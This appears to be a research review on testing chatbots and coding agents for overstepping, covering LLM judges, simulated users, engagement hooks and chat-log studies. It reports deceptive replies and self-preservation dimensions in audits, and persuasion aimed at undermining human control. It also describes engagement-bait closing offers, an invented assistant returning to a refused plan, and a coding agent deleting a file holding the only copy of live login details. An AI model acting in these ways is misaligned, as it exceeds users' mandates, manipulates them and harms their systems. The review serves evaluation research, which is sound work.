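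The designer of a simulated world can easily specify what an agent is allowed to do and which side effects count against it, for example by declaring a block off limits. In chat, people can disagree about both, so a formal measure of excess would still depend on human judgement or a written rubric.

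## Scripted conversations scored by judges

Testers can avoid much of the disagreement about what a user has authorised by scripting the user's side of the conversation. The scorer has less to guess if the script sets out what the user wants and when the user will say no. Several research groups now test assistants roughly this way, with one language model playing the user and another judging the replies.

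### Building the test

The tester starts with a request with a clear scope, such as shortening a pasted email. The tester also writes down the mandate, including any instructions in the system prompt, so the judge doesn't have to infer it.

A simulated user, usually another language model, then continues the conversation. The tester tells it what the person it is playing wants and knows, and when to turn down the assistant's plan or change the subject. Refusals and changes of subject need separate versions of the test, because a refusal is a clearer sign that the user wants the assistant to drop its plan.

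The user can only turn down a plan if the assistant has offered one, so a model that seldom volunteers plans would give the tester few chances to measure persistence. One solution is to start every model from the same saved opening that already contains a plan. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) used a similar method, saving an assistant's first reply and continuing from it twice, once with a simulated user who had an assigned persona and once with a neutral one. In that test each assistant wrote its own opening, whereas a shared opening would contain a plan that most of the models hadn't written. A model might drop such a plan more readily, although Menon and colleagues found that some agents carried on in the direction a weaker agent had taken.

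Finally, the judge scores the transcript against a rubric. The behaviour being scored determines how much of the transcript the judge should be given. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored conversations between assistants and simulated people seeking help. It rated crisis-support skills from the assistant's turns alone, so that the user's reactions couldn't influence the rating, but received the full conversation to count behaviours such as "fails to close" and "scope overreach". A judge of persistence also needs the full conversation, because it includes the user's refusal.

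### Scoring the email example

Suppose the tester extends the email example to four replies after the refusal. The conversation and its scores are invented. The exchange opens as before. In its first reply after the refusal, the assistant rewrites the closing line and offers to draft the message in step four. The user then asks whether "Cheers" is too casual, and the assistant answers without mentioning the plan. When the user moves the meeting to Thursday, the assistant changes the date and adds that the follow-up schedule should start later too. Finally, the user asks for a subject line, and the assistant provides only that.

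The user asked for one item and received nine steps they hadn't asked for, so the size score is nine to one. Two of the four later replies return to the plan, a return rate of 50%.

The tester also needs a control condition in which the user did ask for a plan. The user's opening message now asks for a shorter email and some steps for finding clients, and the assistant's first reply stays the same word for word. The judge should count no unrequested steps. If it still counts nine, it is scoring the reply by its appearance and ignoring the request. In a further version, the user asks for the plan but later withdraws the request, which tests whether the judge accounts for the change.

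| What the user wants | Unrequested steps | Later replies that return to an unwanted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Only the email, and declines the plan | 9 | 2 of 4 |
| The email and a plan, and keeps the plan | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| The email and a plan, but later drops the plan | 0 | 2 of 4 |

The size score counts the steps in the plan, so merging the nine steps into three long ones would lower the score without giving the user less to read. The judge should therefore record the plan's word count as well. We also can't tell from a single conversation whether the assistant does this habitually or did it by chance. Testing that would require many different requests and several runs of each.

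### Audits of model behaviour

No published test appears to score the size of a plan that the user didn't ask for. The closest tests either provide tools that could do this or measure a related behaviour.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that automates most of the steps above. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario in a few sentences. An auditor model then converses with the model under test, playing the user and inventing any tools the scenario needs. It can roll the conversation back and try a different message. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as user deception and self-preservation, and researchers can add their own.

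Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 555 transcripts for each tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results on most dimensions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 had worrying rates of deceiving users. Many of the scenarios gave the model tools and autonomy, so the results are poor evidence about plain chat. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are rarely useful, because they average over many scenarios that weren't designed to elicit the behaviour being scored.

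One of the Petri experiments shows why a control condition is useful. Researchers put models inside fictional companies and let them discover wrongdoing, to see whether they would report it to outsiders. In the control version, the company was doing something harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The models reported the company less often, but some still did. Those models were apparently reacting to the way the story was told. Without the control, the researchers might have taken every report as a response to wrongdoing.

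To study unrequested plans with Petri, a researcher would have to write seeds about ordinary requests and a rubric for counting steps. Bloom, another Anthropic tool, generates tests for one chosen trait and may suit the job better.

Hand-written seeds cover only the situations their writers thought of. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of request that make a model misbehave. One model proposes a category, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Another writes realistic requests that fit it. The model under test answers them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks a given principle. The category's score is the average of these ratings. Rahn and colleagues look for higher-scoring categories either by reinforcement learning or by having a strong model describe what the highest-scoring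 requests have in common.

Rahn and colleagues applied this method to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, and 12 principles drawn from Claude's constitution, such as not being sexist. Both search methods found categories of request that produced worse behaviour than those found by random sampling with the same number of requests. For example, a question about the future of technology was far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Researchers could use the same search to find requests that lead assistants to offer unrequested plans. The method already penalises requests that explicitly ask for the bad behaviour, which partly serves as a control condition. But it tests single requests, so it can't measure persistence, and a high score for one category doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs overall.

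*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 prompts for each rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with Google's 64% of the time. Both figures are averages over very different rules. The study used an edition of OpenAI's Model Spec from before the September 2025 update on scope and other objectives, but the method would work just as well on the newer rules.

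### Tests of user retention

Some benchmarks test for tactics that keep users talking, but they define these tactics differently. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines "user retention" as trying to foster a sense of friendship with the user, which would include a chatbot that posed as a friend but not the email assistant. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to covering the email assistant, with a category for replies that steer users towards prolonged, repeated or unintended interaction.

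*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "engagement hooks" for tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency "beyond what users actually asked for". Avoiding them is one of the nine requirements in its benchmark. The 969 opening messages were either copied or rewritten from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Twenty-six models replied to them, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the main judge.

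Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rule on engagement hooks in 36.3% of the relevant checks without extended thinking and in 34.1% with the largest thinking budget. xAI's Grok-4.7 had the lowest rate of the 26 models. These rates don't estimate how common hooks are in ordinary use, because the researchers selected messages that had already led an older model to break a rule. Most of the messages are also small talk or personal reflection, not requests for work on something like an email. The judge gives only a yes or no, so a nine-step plan and a single "Shall I go on?" could get the same verdict.

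Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations that ChatGPT had held with real users. At each turn, the tested model saw the original conversation so far and wrote its own reply. The user messages are realistic, but they always respond to ChatGPT's replies, so no user could reject a plan that the tested model had proposed. Grok-4.7 failed 20.1% of the checks across all nine requirements, compared with 13.8% on opening messages, partly because each check covered several replies.

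*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on simulated users, with 1,000 cases taken from the logs of a large Chinese assistant. After each reply, the simulated user writes another message, rates how the conversation is going and decides whether to leave. The researchers also counted how many first replies ended with a routine offer to continue. Of the seven assistants tested, Claude Opus 4.8 did this most often, in 66.7% of cases. The next-highest did it in 35.2% and the lowest in 21.4%.

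These figures are among the clearest measurements of mild steering in a controlled test. However, an offer to make the email even shorter would presumably count the same as an offer to find ten more clients. Assistants that made more offers tended to have shorter conversations (a correlation of 0.83), so the offers didn't obviously keep people talking. But there were only seven assistants, and Claude's figure is so far from the others that it may account for much of the correlation. Claude had both the most users who left satisfied and the most who gave up. Hong and colleagues caution that the pattern may partly reflect how their simulator ends conversations.

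To separate useful offers from surplus ones, a tester has to know when the original job was finished. *Asking Forever* (2026), a paper on models that prolong conversations, uses a judge that lists the explicit requirements in the user's first message and checks whether the assistant has met them all. The judge ignores the quality of the answer and anything the user asks for later. A test of excess would have to take those later requests into account, or the judge would count work the user had asked for, such as a new closing line, as surplus.

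### Tests of unprompted persuasion

An assistant can also pursue an aim by arguing for it. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models try to change a user's mind without being told to. It used an earlier benchmark of 600 claims but removed the part of the system prompt that told the model to persuade. A simulated user expresses doubt about a claim, and the judge decides whether the model's first reply tries, however unconvincingly, to persuade the user to accept it.

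Chang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, before and after fine-tuning it on about 1,000 truthful arguments for harmless claims.

| Type of claim | Attempts before fine-tuning | Attempts after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
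| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |

In one exchange, a user said that fresh and bottled juice taste much the same to them. The original model called this a thoughtful perspective and mentioned some advantages of each. The fine-tuned model insisted that the taste of fresh juice is "simply unparalleled".

The user hadn't asked the model to talk them out of bottled juice, but not every attempt at persuasion is excessive. The original model also argued for 91% of the harmless factual claims, and a user who doubts a true fact would often expect a correction. The 78% for controversial claims is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues describe the original model's replies as typically balanced, so the judge may have counted a summary of the opposing view as persuasion. The test also counts only arguments for the claim, so a model that pushed the user further against it would go uncounted. Since these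 rates cover one reply each, they don't show whether the model would stop if the user asked it to.

### Checking the judge

Ahmed and colleagues found it straightforward to score a rule that refusals should normally take one sentence. But the wording of a rule about preventing imminent harm led judges to mislabel replies that kept to its spirit. A rubric for unrequested plans should therefore have the judge count things where possible, such as steps the user did not ask for, because a count leaves less room for interpretation than a question like "Was the assistant too eager?"

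Comparing a judge's labels with human ones can show whether it applies the rubric as people would. Huang and colleagues had two people label each of 20 replies for engagement hooks, and the pairs agreed on 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human labels 82.5% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.5% and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%, which is little better than chance. Across all nine requirements GPT-5.4 agreed with people 71.7% of the time, so an overall check would have hidden how badly it did on hooks. Twenty replies is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to validate a judge separately for each behaviour.

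Huang and colleagues also paraphrased a few of the user's messages without changing their meaning, and the verdict on engagement hooks flipped in 14 of 36 comparisons, the highest rate of any requirement. Some flips were probably random variation, since the model wrote a new reply each time. Comparisons between models seem more reliable, because the models' ranking across all nine requirements hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude as judge.

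A judge may also favour models from its own company. In the Petri experiments, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did. Averaging over judges from several companies reduces this bias. When their judge compared two replies, Hong and colleagues showed it the pair in both orders, because swapping the order changed its verdict 9.3% of the time.

Length can distort a judge's scores here because an unrequested plan makes a reply longer. When Hong and colleagues gave assistants a profile of the user, most assistants wrote shorter replies, and the more an assistant shortened its replies, the lower the judge rated them (a correlation of 0.96). The judge may favour long answers, or the assistants may have cut something useful. Yet verbosity was one of the most common problems in the real conversations behind the benchmark. A judge asked to choose the more helpful reply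 might well prefer the email with nine extra steps, so preference scores are a poor measure of excess. One possible check is to add an equally long reply that uses the extra words to explain the edits, which should score zero for unrequested steps.

Even a judge without these biases has to work out what the user wanted. Hong and colleagues tested this on 800 pairs of replies for which they knew which reply a real user had chosen. Human annotators picked the user's choice 83% of the time, and prompted general-purpose models did so 55% to 65% of the time. A judge trained on real users' choices reached 77%, or 82% when it also had a profile of the user. A scripted test avoids part of this problem because the tester can tell the judge what the user wanted.

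Testers can also check the judge by planting errors for it to find. In *RankJudge* (2026), the judge compares two conversations, one of which contains a single faulty reply, and has to identify the faulty round and the type of fault. To check whether a judge can detect persistence, a tester could insert one return to the rejected plan into a clean conversation and see whether the judge finds it.

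### Simulated users who are too agreeable

A simulated user who accepts every offer can hide excessive behaviour from the scores. If the assistant offers to draft a message and the user says yes, the message becomes part of the task. Simulated users also tend to ask more questions than real users, and each extra question gives the assistant permission to say more. In the Petri experiments, the auditor's messages contained 5.8 times as many questions as real users' messages and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

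A user who pushes too hard is no better. Early versions of Petri's auditor sometimes pressured a model into behaviour that the researchers cared about only if it was spontaneous, and sometimes gave up after one setback. Anthropic improved the balance by rewriting the auditor's instructions but says it is still imperfect. In *PersonaChatBench*, the simulated user doesn't see the scoring rubric or the judge's feedback, which makes it harder for the user to steer the assistant towards a particular score. Having the user give a fixed refusal at a preset turn would also help.

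To make simulated users more realistic, Hong and colleagues gave the simulator three messages that real people had written after similar replies. With Kimi K3 as the simulator, this modestly raised the similarity between simulated and real conversations, from 0.59 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Anthropic has released Dish, an add-on for Petri that makes the assistant's side of the test more realistic. It runs tests with a model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model, which should make it harder for the model to distinguish the test from real use.

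### Separating warnings and questions from steering

A judge that looks for unrequested content will also flag safety warnings. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should try proactively to prevent imminent harm, so a warning can be within its mandate even if the user didn't request it. Petri's developers had a related problem with judges, which sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, contrary to the rubric, because something else in it deserved attention. Adding separate scoring dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" seemed to help. A test of steering could likewise score warnings, verbosity and flattery separately.

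The tester could also use paired prompts, asking the assistant to shorten two versions of the email, only one of which contains the client's bank details. If the assistant warns only about the bank details, it is responding to a risk. If it adds a warning to both emails, something other than that risk must explain the habit.

The same approach works for clarifying questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses tasks labelled vague or clear, and reports how often a model asks about the vague ones and how often it answers the clear ones directly. A model that always asked questions would score perfectly on the vague tasks and zero on the clear ones. In a test of steering, a judge would normally count a question about a vague request as clarification. If the request was already clear, the judge would still need to check whether the user's answer could change the model's reply.

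## Records of real chats: how often the assistant steers

Scripted tests show how an assistant treats invented users, while saved chats with real people can show how often it steers in ordinary use and whether people go along with it. But nobody wrote down the mandate for these chats, so researchers have to infer from the text what the user wanted.

The most direct evidence comes from InVivoGPT, a collection of ChatGPT histories from 300 people, gathered for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). Participants used their right under European data protection law to request a copy of their histories from OpenAI, then donated them for a small payment. The collection contains about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. The analysis covers January 2023 to October 2025, because too few participants were active in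 other months.

Most studies of this kind use WildChat, whose users knew that researchers would see their messages. The InVivoGPT participants mostly wrote their messages before they had heard of the study, so they had less reason to change their usual behaviour. Their conversations were also longer, averaging 6.0 turns compared with 2.6 for a sample of regular WildChat users. However, the participants were not typical of the public. Each had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, 61% were men and 63% were under 35. People with embarrassing chat histories may also have declined to take part.

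### What counted as steering

Karnam and colleagues define steering as a follow-up question or a request for more information at the end of a reply. They used GPT-4o to label each reply, together with the user's next message, in one of three ways: the user took up the suggestion or gave the information, the user did neither, or the assistant did not steer. A conversation counted as "followed" if the user took up at least one suggestion, and as "not followed" if the assistant made suggestions but the user took up none.

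In the email example, the offer to draft the message in step four would count as an attempt. If the user then asked whether "Cheers" is too casual, the attempt would be labelled "not followed". The nine-step plan would not count unless the assistant ended its reply with a question about it. The question "Does the client already know you?" would count as successful steering if the user answered it, even though the answer helps with the original request.

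To check the labels, two of the researchers labelled 262 turns by hand and a third settled their disagreements. The first two had a Cohen's kappa of 83.4%, which corrects for chance agreement. GPT-4o matched the final human labels 75% of the time. Karnam and colleagues report that the human and model figures were close across all their labelling tasks, and take this as a sign that people found the work almost as hard as the model did.

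But the two figures are on different scales. If the three labels were as common in the checked sample as in the whole dataset, two people guessing in those proportions would agree 42% of the time, and a kappa of 83.4% would correspond to actual agreement of 0.42 + 0.834 × 0.58, or about 90%. So GPT-4o was probably considerably less reliable than the people were. A quarter of its labels were wrong, and the overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether it tended to overcount or undercount steering.

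### How often users followed a suggestion

| | Followed | Not followed | No attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 18.3% | 24.6% | 57.1% |
| Conversations | 30.1% | 30.2% | 39.7% |

ChatGPT tried to steer in about 43% of turns, and users went along just over 40% of the time when it did. That rate of steering is within the range Hong and colleagues found for closing offers from seven newer assistants, but their study used simulated users and counted only routine offers to continue.

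The measured take-up rate is probably higher than the rate for all offers. GPT-4o needed to see the user's next message to label a turn, so the analysis left out single-turn conversations and the last reply in every other conversation. A user who reads "Shall I find ten more firms?" and closes the window has declined the offer, but that refusal isn't counted.

"Not followed" also covers both users who said no and users who ignored the offer and asked about something else. A study of persistence would need to separate these reactions and then check whether the assistant made the same offer again, but the published results do neither.

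How often users followed ChatGPT's suggestions varied with the role they gave it, which GPT-4o labelled as companion, assistant or advisor. Users followed at least one suggestion in 42.3% of companion conversations, 34.4% of assistant conversations and 25.3% of advisor conversations. In a further 55.6% of advisor conversations and 30.1% of assistant conversations, ChatGPT made suggestions but users followed none of them.

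The companion figures may mean that people are easier to lead when they treat the system as a friend, but they may also reflect roleplay, which made up 43.3% of companion conversations. Replies in roleplay often end by asking what the user's character does next, and a user who answers is continuing the roleplay they asked for. The advisor figures also need some caution, because no mix of three separate groups with these rates could produce the overall rates in the table. GPT-4o assigned roles turn by turn, so some conversations may count under more than one role.

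ChatGPT's tone and the user's openness were also correlated with whether users followed its suggestions. Users disclosed personal data in about 60% of the conversations where they followed a suggestion, compared with about 40% of those where they followed none. This is weak evidence that steering draws out private information for its own sake, because if ChatGPT asks about a user's symptoms to answer a health question, the reply counts as both a followed suggestion and a disclosure.

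### The rise after GPT-4o

The most striking result is a rise in how often users followed a suggestion. Karnam and colleagues report that users did so in about 11% of conversations before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and that the share later rose to almost 50%. However, the accompanying graph is labelled as showing the average percentage of each participant's turns, and half of all turns would be a far more dramatic finding than half of all conversations.

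Judging by the other results, the graph most likely shows turns, while the 11% and 50% refer to conversations. Karnam and colleagues write that cases with no attempt stayed in the majority throughout, which fits the overall figure for turns (57.1%) but not the one for conversations (39.7%). If most turns contained no attempt and users followed a suggestion in almost half of all turns, hardly any turns would be left for suggestions that users did not follow, yet these make up a quarter of turns overall.

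A measure based on conversations rises with their length, even if the assistant steers no more often. If users follow a suggestion after a fraction $p$ of replies, and a conversation has $n$ replies that could be scored, the chance that it counts as "followed" is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

assuming that the replies are independent. With $p$ at 10%, a conversation with two such replies has a 19% chance of counting and one with six has a 47% chance. Conversations that involved steering did get longer after GPT-4o, so length could account for part of the rise. The average share of turns is a better guide to whether ChatGPT became more inclined to steer, and Karnam and colleagues describe that as shifting upwards too, but they don't clearly separate its size from the figures for conversations.

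People also used ChatGPT differently by then. Compared with conversations on GPT-3.5, those on GPT-4o were 52% less likely to be about programming, 186% more likely to be roleplay and 33% more likely to be about health. The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month rose from around 40% to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Roleplay and conversations about health both give an assistant good reasons to end with a question, so even an unchanged model would probably have steered more in 2025 than in 2023.

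Later versions of ChatGPT plausibly made more offers, which could explain some of the rise from 11% to almost 50%. But users and their requests also changed between the periods compared, so the rise alone doesn't show how much the model contributed. The donated files record which model wrote each reply, so researchers could get a much better estimate by comparing models on similar requests at the same point in a conversation.

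### Useful questions and surplus offers

Many of the suggestions that users followed were probably useful. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary assistant with Wayfinding AI, which was built to ask for context. Users replied to Wayfinding AI with clarifying information much more often. For example, someone who wanted to know how often to work out told it "I enjoy walking" when it asked which activities they liked. With the ordinary assistant, users were more likely to volunteer details unprompted, change topic or stop earlier. Wayfinding AI would count as very successful at steering by the InVivoGPT measure, but the paper presents the assistant's questions as a benefit to users.

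Other logs suggest that assistants have asked too few clarifying questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined how people and language models establish that they understand each other, and found that in real conversations people were three times as likely as the models to clarify something and sixteen times as likely to make a follow-up request. This doesn't contradict the InVivoGPT results, because an assistant can end every reply with "Would you like a checklist?" and still never ask what the user meant. Cutting all closing questions would therefore remove some that assistants should probably ask more often.

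A narrower definition of steering gives a much lower rate. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) looked for proposals in a sample of English WildChat conversations with at least three user messages. It defines a proposal as a choice the assistant initiates about how it will proceed, which excludes advice for the user to carry out. After checking, there were 395 proposals in 9,410 assistant turns that a user had answered, or about one for every 24 turns. ChatGPT attempted to steer about ten times as often by the InVivoGPT measure. The datasets also differ, but much of the gap presumably comes from excluding ordinary questions and advice.

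The same work divides users' reactions more finely, into explicit acceptance, acceptance within limits, implicit acceptance, revision, rejection and no uptake. Implicit acceptance means that the user advances the proposed activity without ever agreeing to it. An example would be a user who replied "make it warmer" after the email assistant drafted the step-four message. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* finds that such interactions often continue without explicit agreement, and warns that its labels describe what users did, not how much they authorised.

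That warning applies to every measure of take-up. A user may ask for a warmer message because they want to send it, or because it is already on the screen and fixing it is easier than explaining that they never wanted it. To distinguish these motives, researchers would have to ask users soon afterwards whether they had welcomed the offer. InVivoGPT's survey covered participants' general use of chatbots, and the analysis of steering does not include their opinions of particular suggestions.

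Both definitions would also miss most unrequested plans. A nine-step plan in the middle of a reply isn't a closing question, and it isn't a proposal about how the assistant will proceed, because the user is supposed to carry it out. Either dataset could therefore show a low rate of steering even if unrequested plans were common.

### Closing offers as a product choice

Some offers come from the instructions a business gives its assistant. *WaLLM* (2025), a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, used a separate prompt to generate six follow-up questions that the user could ask. The prompt's stated aim is to catch users' curiosity and "make them want to keep using the chatbot". Two of the questions must go deeper into the user's topic, and two must move to a different but closely related one. The prompt for the main reply also tells the model to do more than answer the query.

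WaLLM's users may not want these suggestions, but the model makes them because its developers told it to. A high rate of steering in WaLLM's logs would therefore be weak evidence about the model's own tendencies. Donated logs of other chat products usually leave out the system prompt, so researchers can't tell whether the developers asked for any steering they find.

OpenAI controls both ChatGPT and the model behind it, and outsiders seldom know which of them caused a change. In March 2026, MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reported complaints about replies that ended by promising intriguing information. Some users claimed that the information didn't exist or that ChatGPT never produced it when asked. Within two days of the first post about these endings, people had added several guides to stopping them.

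MediaCat noted that the increase coincided with GPT-5.4 and suggested that a focus on long conversations might be responsible, though it allowed that the increase might not be deliberate. The timing doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 was responsible, because OpenAI had updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3 to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and improve conversational flow, two days before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. The March 16 update that cut teaser-style phrasing was also to GPT-5.3 Instant. User complaints can't be used to estimate how often the assistant makes these offers, since people who like them or don't notice them have no reason to post.

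Still, the March 16 update is good evidence that the phrasing was common enough for OpenAI to want less of it. In its note, OpenAI also says the update improved the tone of follow-ups, citing examples such as "I can tell you these three things that…". But it gives no rates before or after the update, and it describes a change of wording and tone, so an assistant could stop writing "You'll never believe…" and still offer to find ten more firms just as often.

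Frequent updates also make it hard to identify trends in chat logs. Between January 22 and May 28, 2026, OpenAI announced five changes to the style or personality of its Instant models. The first was a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, so a log that records only the model's name would not show the change. The subject of a conversation can also affect which model replies. In October 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT was directing sensitive parts of conversations to particular models, so different models may partly explain a difference between mental health chats and coding chats.

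InVivoGPT's analysis ends that same month. GPT-5 had already become ChatGPT's default by then, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The study therefore describes ChatGPT's behaviour up to late 2025 and does not cover the models that the teaser complaints are about.

### Do suggestions keep people talking?

Karnam and colleagues conclude that successful steering leads to deeper and longer interactions, because conversations with steering grew longer after GPT-4o. But a long conversation gives the assistant more chances to make a suggestion that the user accepts, so length could cause the steering. Someone with a big project will also talk for longer and welcome more suggestions. In Hong and colleagues' test with simulated users, the assistants that made more closing offers tended to have shorter conversations.

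The same difficulty affects research on more worrying kinds of engagement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) tested whether certain types of message predict how much longer a conversation will last, controlling for where in the conversation they appear. Messages expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Chatbot messages that ascribed grand significance to something were also among the strongest predictors. However, the romantic messages could come from the user or the chatbot, and a user who is already absorbed in the conversation may both invite such messages and keep writing. If these messages do prolong conversations, they can do so without a closing offer, so counting closing offers would miss them.

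An experiment can avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning who receives suggestions. Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, did this with teams of computer science students who spent four months building a web application. All of them could use a chatbot based on GPT-4. One group's version also suggested follow-up questions, gave advice on writing prompts and offered improved versions of the student's prompts. Another group's version received extra context about the project, and a control group had the plain chatbot.

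Students with the suggestions averaged 3.3 prompts per conversation, compared with 3.1 in the control group, and the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the students who were offered follow-up questions or improved prompts used them, though less as the project went on. They gave the chatbot's helpfulness an average rating of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.9 in the control group. Survey replies fell from 47 in the first round to 13 in the last, so the later ratings come from very few people. But Wittig and colleagues found no systematic difference in initial attitudes between students who stayed and those who dropped out.

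This is some evidence against the idea that any suggestion prolongs a conversation, but the offers that ChatGPT's users complained about may still do so. The suggestions in this study were meant to help students with a project they already had to finish, and they came with advice on prompting that may have shortened conversations. The final analysis of behaviour covered only 64 students across all three groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The study also used GPT-4, which is an old model.

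The groups differed more clearly in what they used the chatbot for. Students chose a purpose from a list at the start of each conversation. Those who received suggestions chose code generation in 44% of conversations, compared with about 30% in the control group, where questions about the programming language were more common. Wittig and colleagues don't know why. The students chose a purpose before seeing any suggestions in that conversation, so any effect would have to come from habits formed in earlier ones. With only seven to nine teams in each group, a few teams with unusual habits could also explain the difference. If the effect is real, the suggestions changed what students asked for without making them talk for longer, and researchers who measured only conversation length would have missed it.

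## Controlled tests of assistants that can act

In an ordinary chat, an assistant that oversteps can only write something the user didn't want, but an agent can act on its idea. If the email assistant had access to the user's mailbox and contacts, it could send the step-four message to ten firms instead of just offering to draft it, and the user couldn't take the message back once they had read it.

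Tools also make some kinds of excess easier to measure. People may disagree about whether a nine-step plan was welcome, but researchers can check a log to see whether the agent sent the messages. Most of the tests so far use coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. A coding agent is a language model combined with a product built around it, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The product supplies the model's instructions and tools, and controls when the agent has to ask for permission.

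### Setting traps in harmless tasks

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests that they could complete without overstepping. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old settings file that holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

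The study defines an overeager action as

$$\text{Overeager}(op) \iff op \notin A \;\land\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\lor\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action $op$ outside that set is overeager if it changes something ($\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}$ is not empty) or if it reads something on a list of sensitive places, such as saved passwords. Text alone never counts, so an agent that proposed a huge reorganisation of the folder and waited for an answer would score zero.

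Each scenario contains traps, which are fixed rules that detect particular oversteps, such as deleting the login details. A run counts as overeager if it sets off at least one trap. Qu and colleagues generated 505 candidate scenarios from 101 hand-designed ones and put them through several automatic checks. The agent had to be able to finish the task without setting off a trap, for example. The most unusual check used three scripted agents, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. If $T$ is the set of traps that an agent sets off, a scenario passed only if

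$$T_{\text{cautious}} \subseteq T_{\text{moderate}} \subseteq T_{\text{overeager}} \quad \text{and} \quad T_{\text{cautious}} \neq T_{\text{overeager}}$$

In a scenario about clearing out an unfamiliar folder, the cautious script deleted only temporary files and set off no traps. The moderate script also deleted an old database file, which set off one trap, and the overeager script deleted whole folders and set off two. A scenario would fail if all three scripts set off the same traps, because it couldn't distinguish careful agents from careless ones.

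The check on the three scripts rejected no candidates. Only five failed at any stage, all because they duplicated others. The check also can't show that the traps are in the right places, because the same designers decided what the user had authorised.

To test that, two people labelled 50 of the runs. The rules had flagged 25 as overeager, and the annotators' verdict matched 19 of those flags and added none. The annotators could see the rules' verdict but only the first 200 characters of the prompt, so it isn't surprising that they found nothing the rules had missed. Qu and colleagues trace the six false alarms to a faulty trap in one type of scenario, which accounts for 15 of the 500 scenarios.

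### Stating the scope or leaving it out

Early versions of the scenarios included a block called "Scope of consent", which stated what the agent was allowed to do. Qu and colleagues suspected that agents were just matching their actions to this text, so they ran 76 scenarios on Claude Code with and without it, keeping everything else the same.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the block | Overeager runs without it |
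|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The most quoted result, the rise from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of 76 runs), comes from Claude Code running GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model. All three increases are statistically significant, and Sonnet's is somewhat smaller.

The effect was much smaller in the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, where Qu and colleagues varied how clearly the prompt stated the limits, along with four other features. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that didn't mention limits, 12.2% of those with a hint in a project file, and 11.8% of those that explicitly stated what was out of scope. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval of about −5 to +10 points for the 2.6-point difference between the first and last figures. Stating the limits may therefore have helped a little, but an average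 effect of 17 points is very unlikely.

Qu and colleagues describe the larger figure as an upper bound for a sensitive group of scenarios. They hand-picked the 76, and the results for that set were unstable. With a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the block was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Stating the scope can greatly reduce overstepping in some tasks, but it isn't a dependable safeguard, and plenty of overstepping remained in the main benchmark.

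A chat test with the prompt "Shorten this email and do nothing else" measures whether the assistant follows an explicit limit. When the prompt is only "Shorten this email", the assistant has to infer the limit, as it usually does in ordinary use. A tester should therefore give the written mandate to the judge but leave it out of the assistant's prompt, or run both versions and report the results separately.

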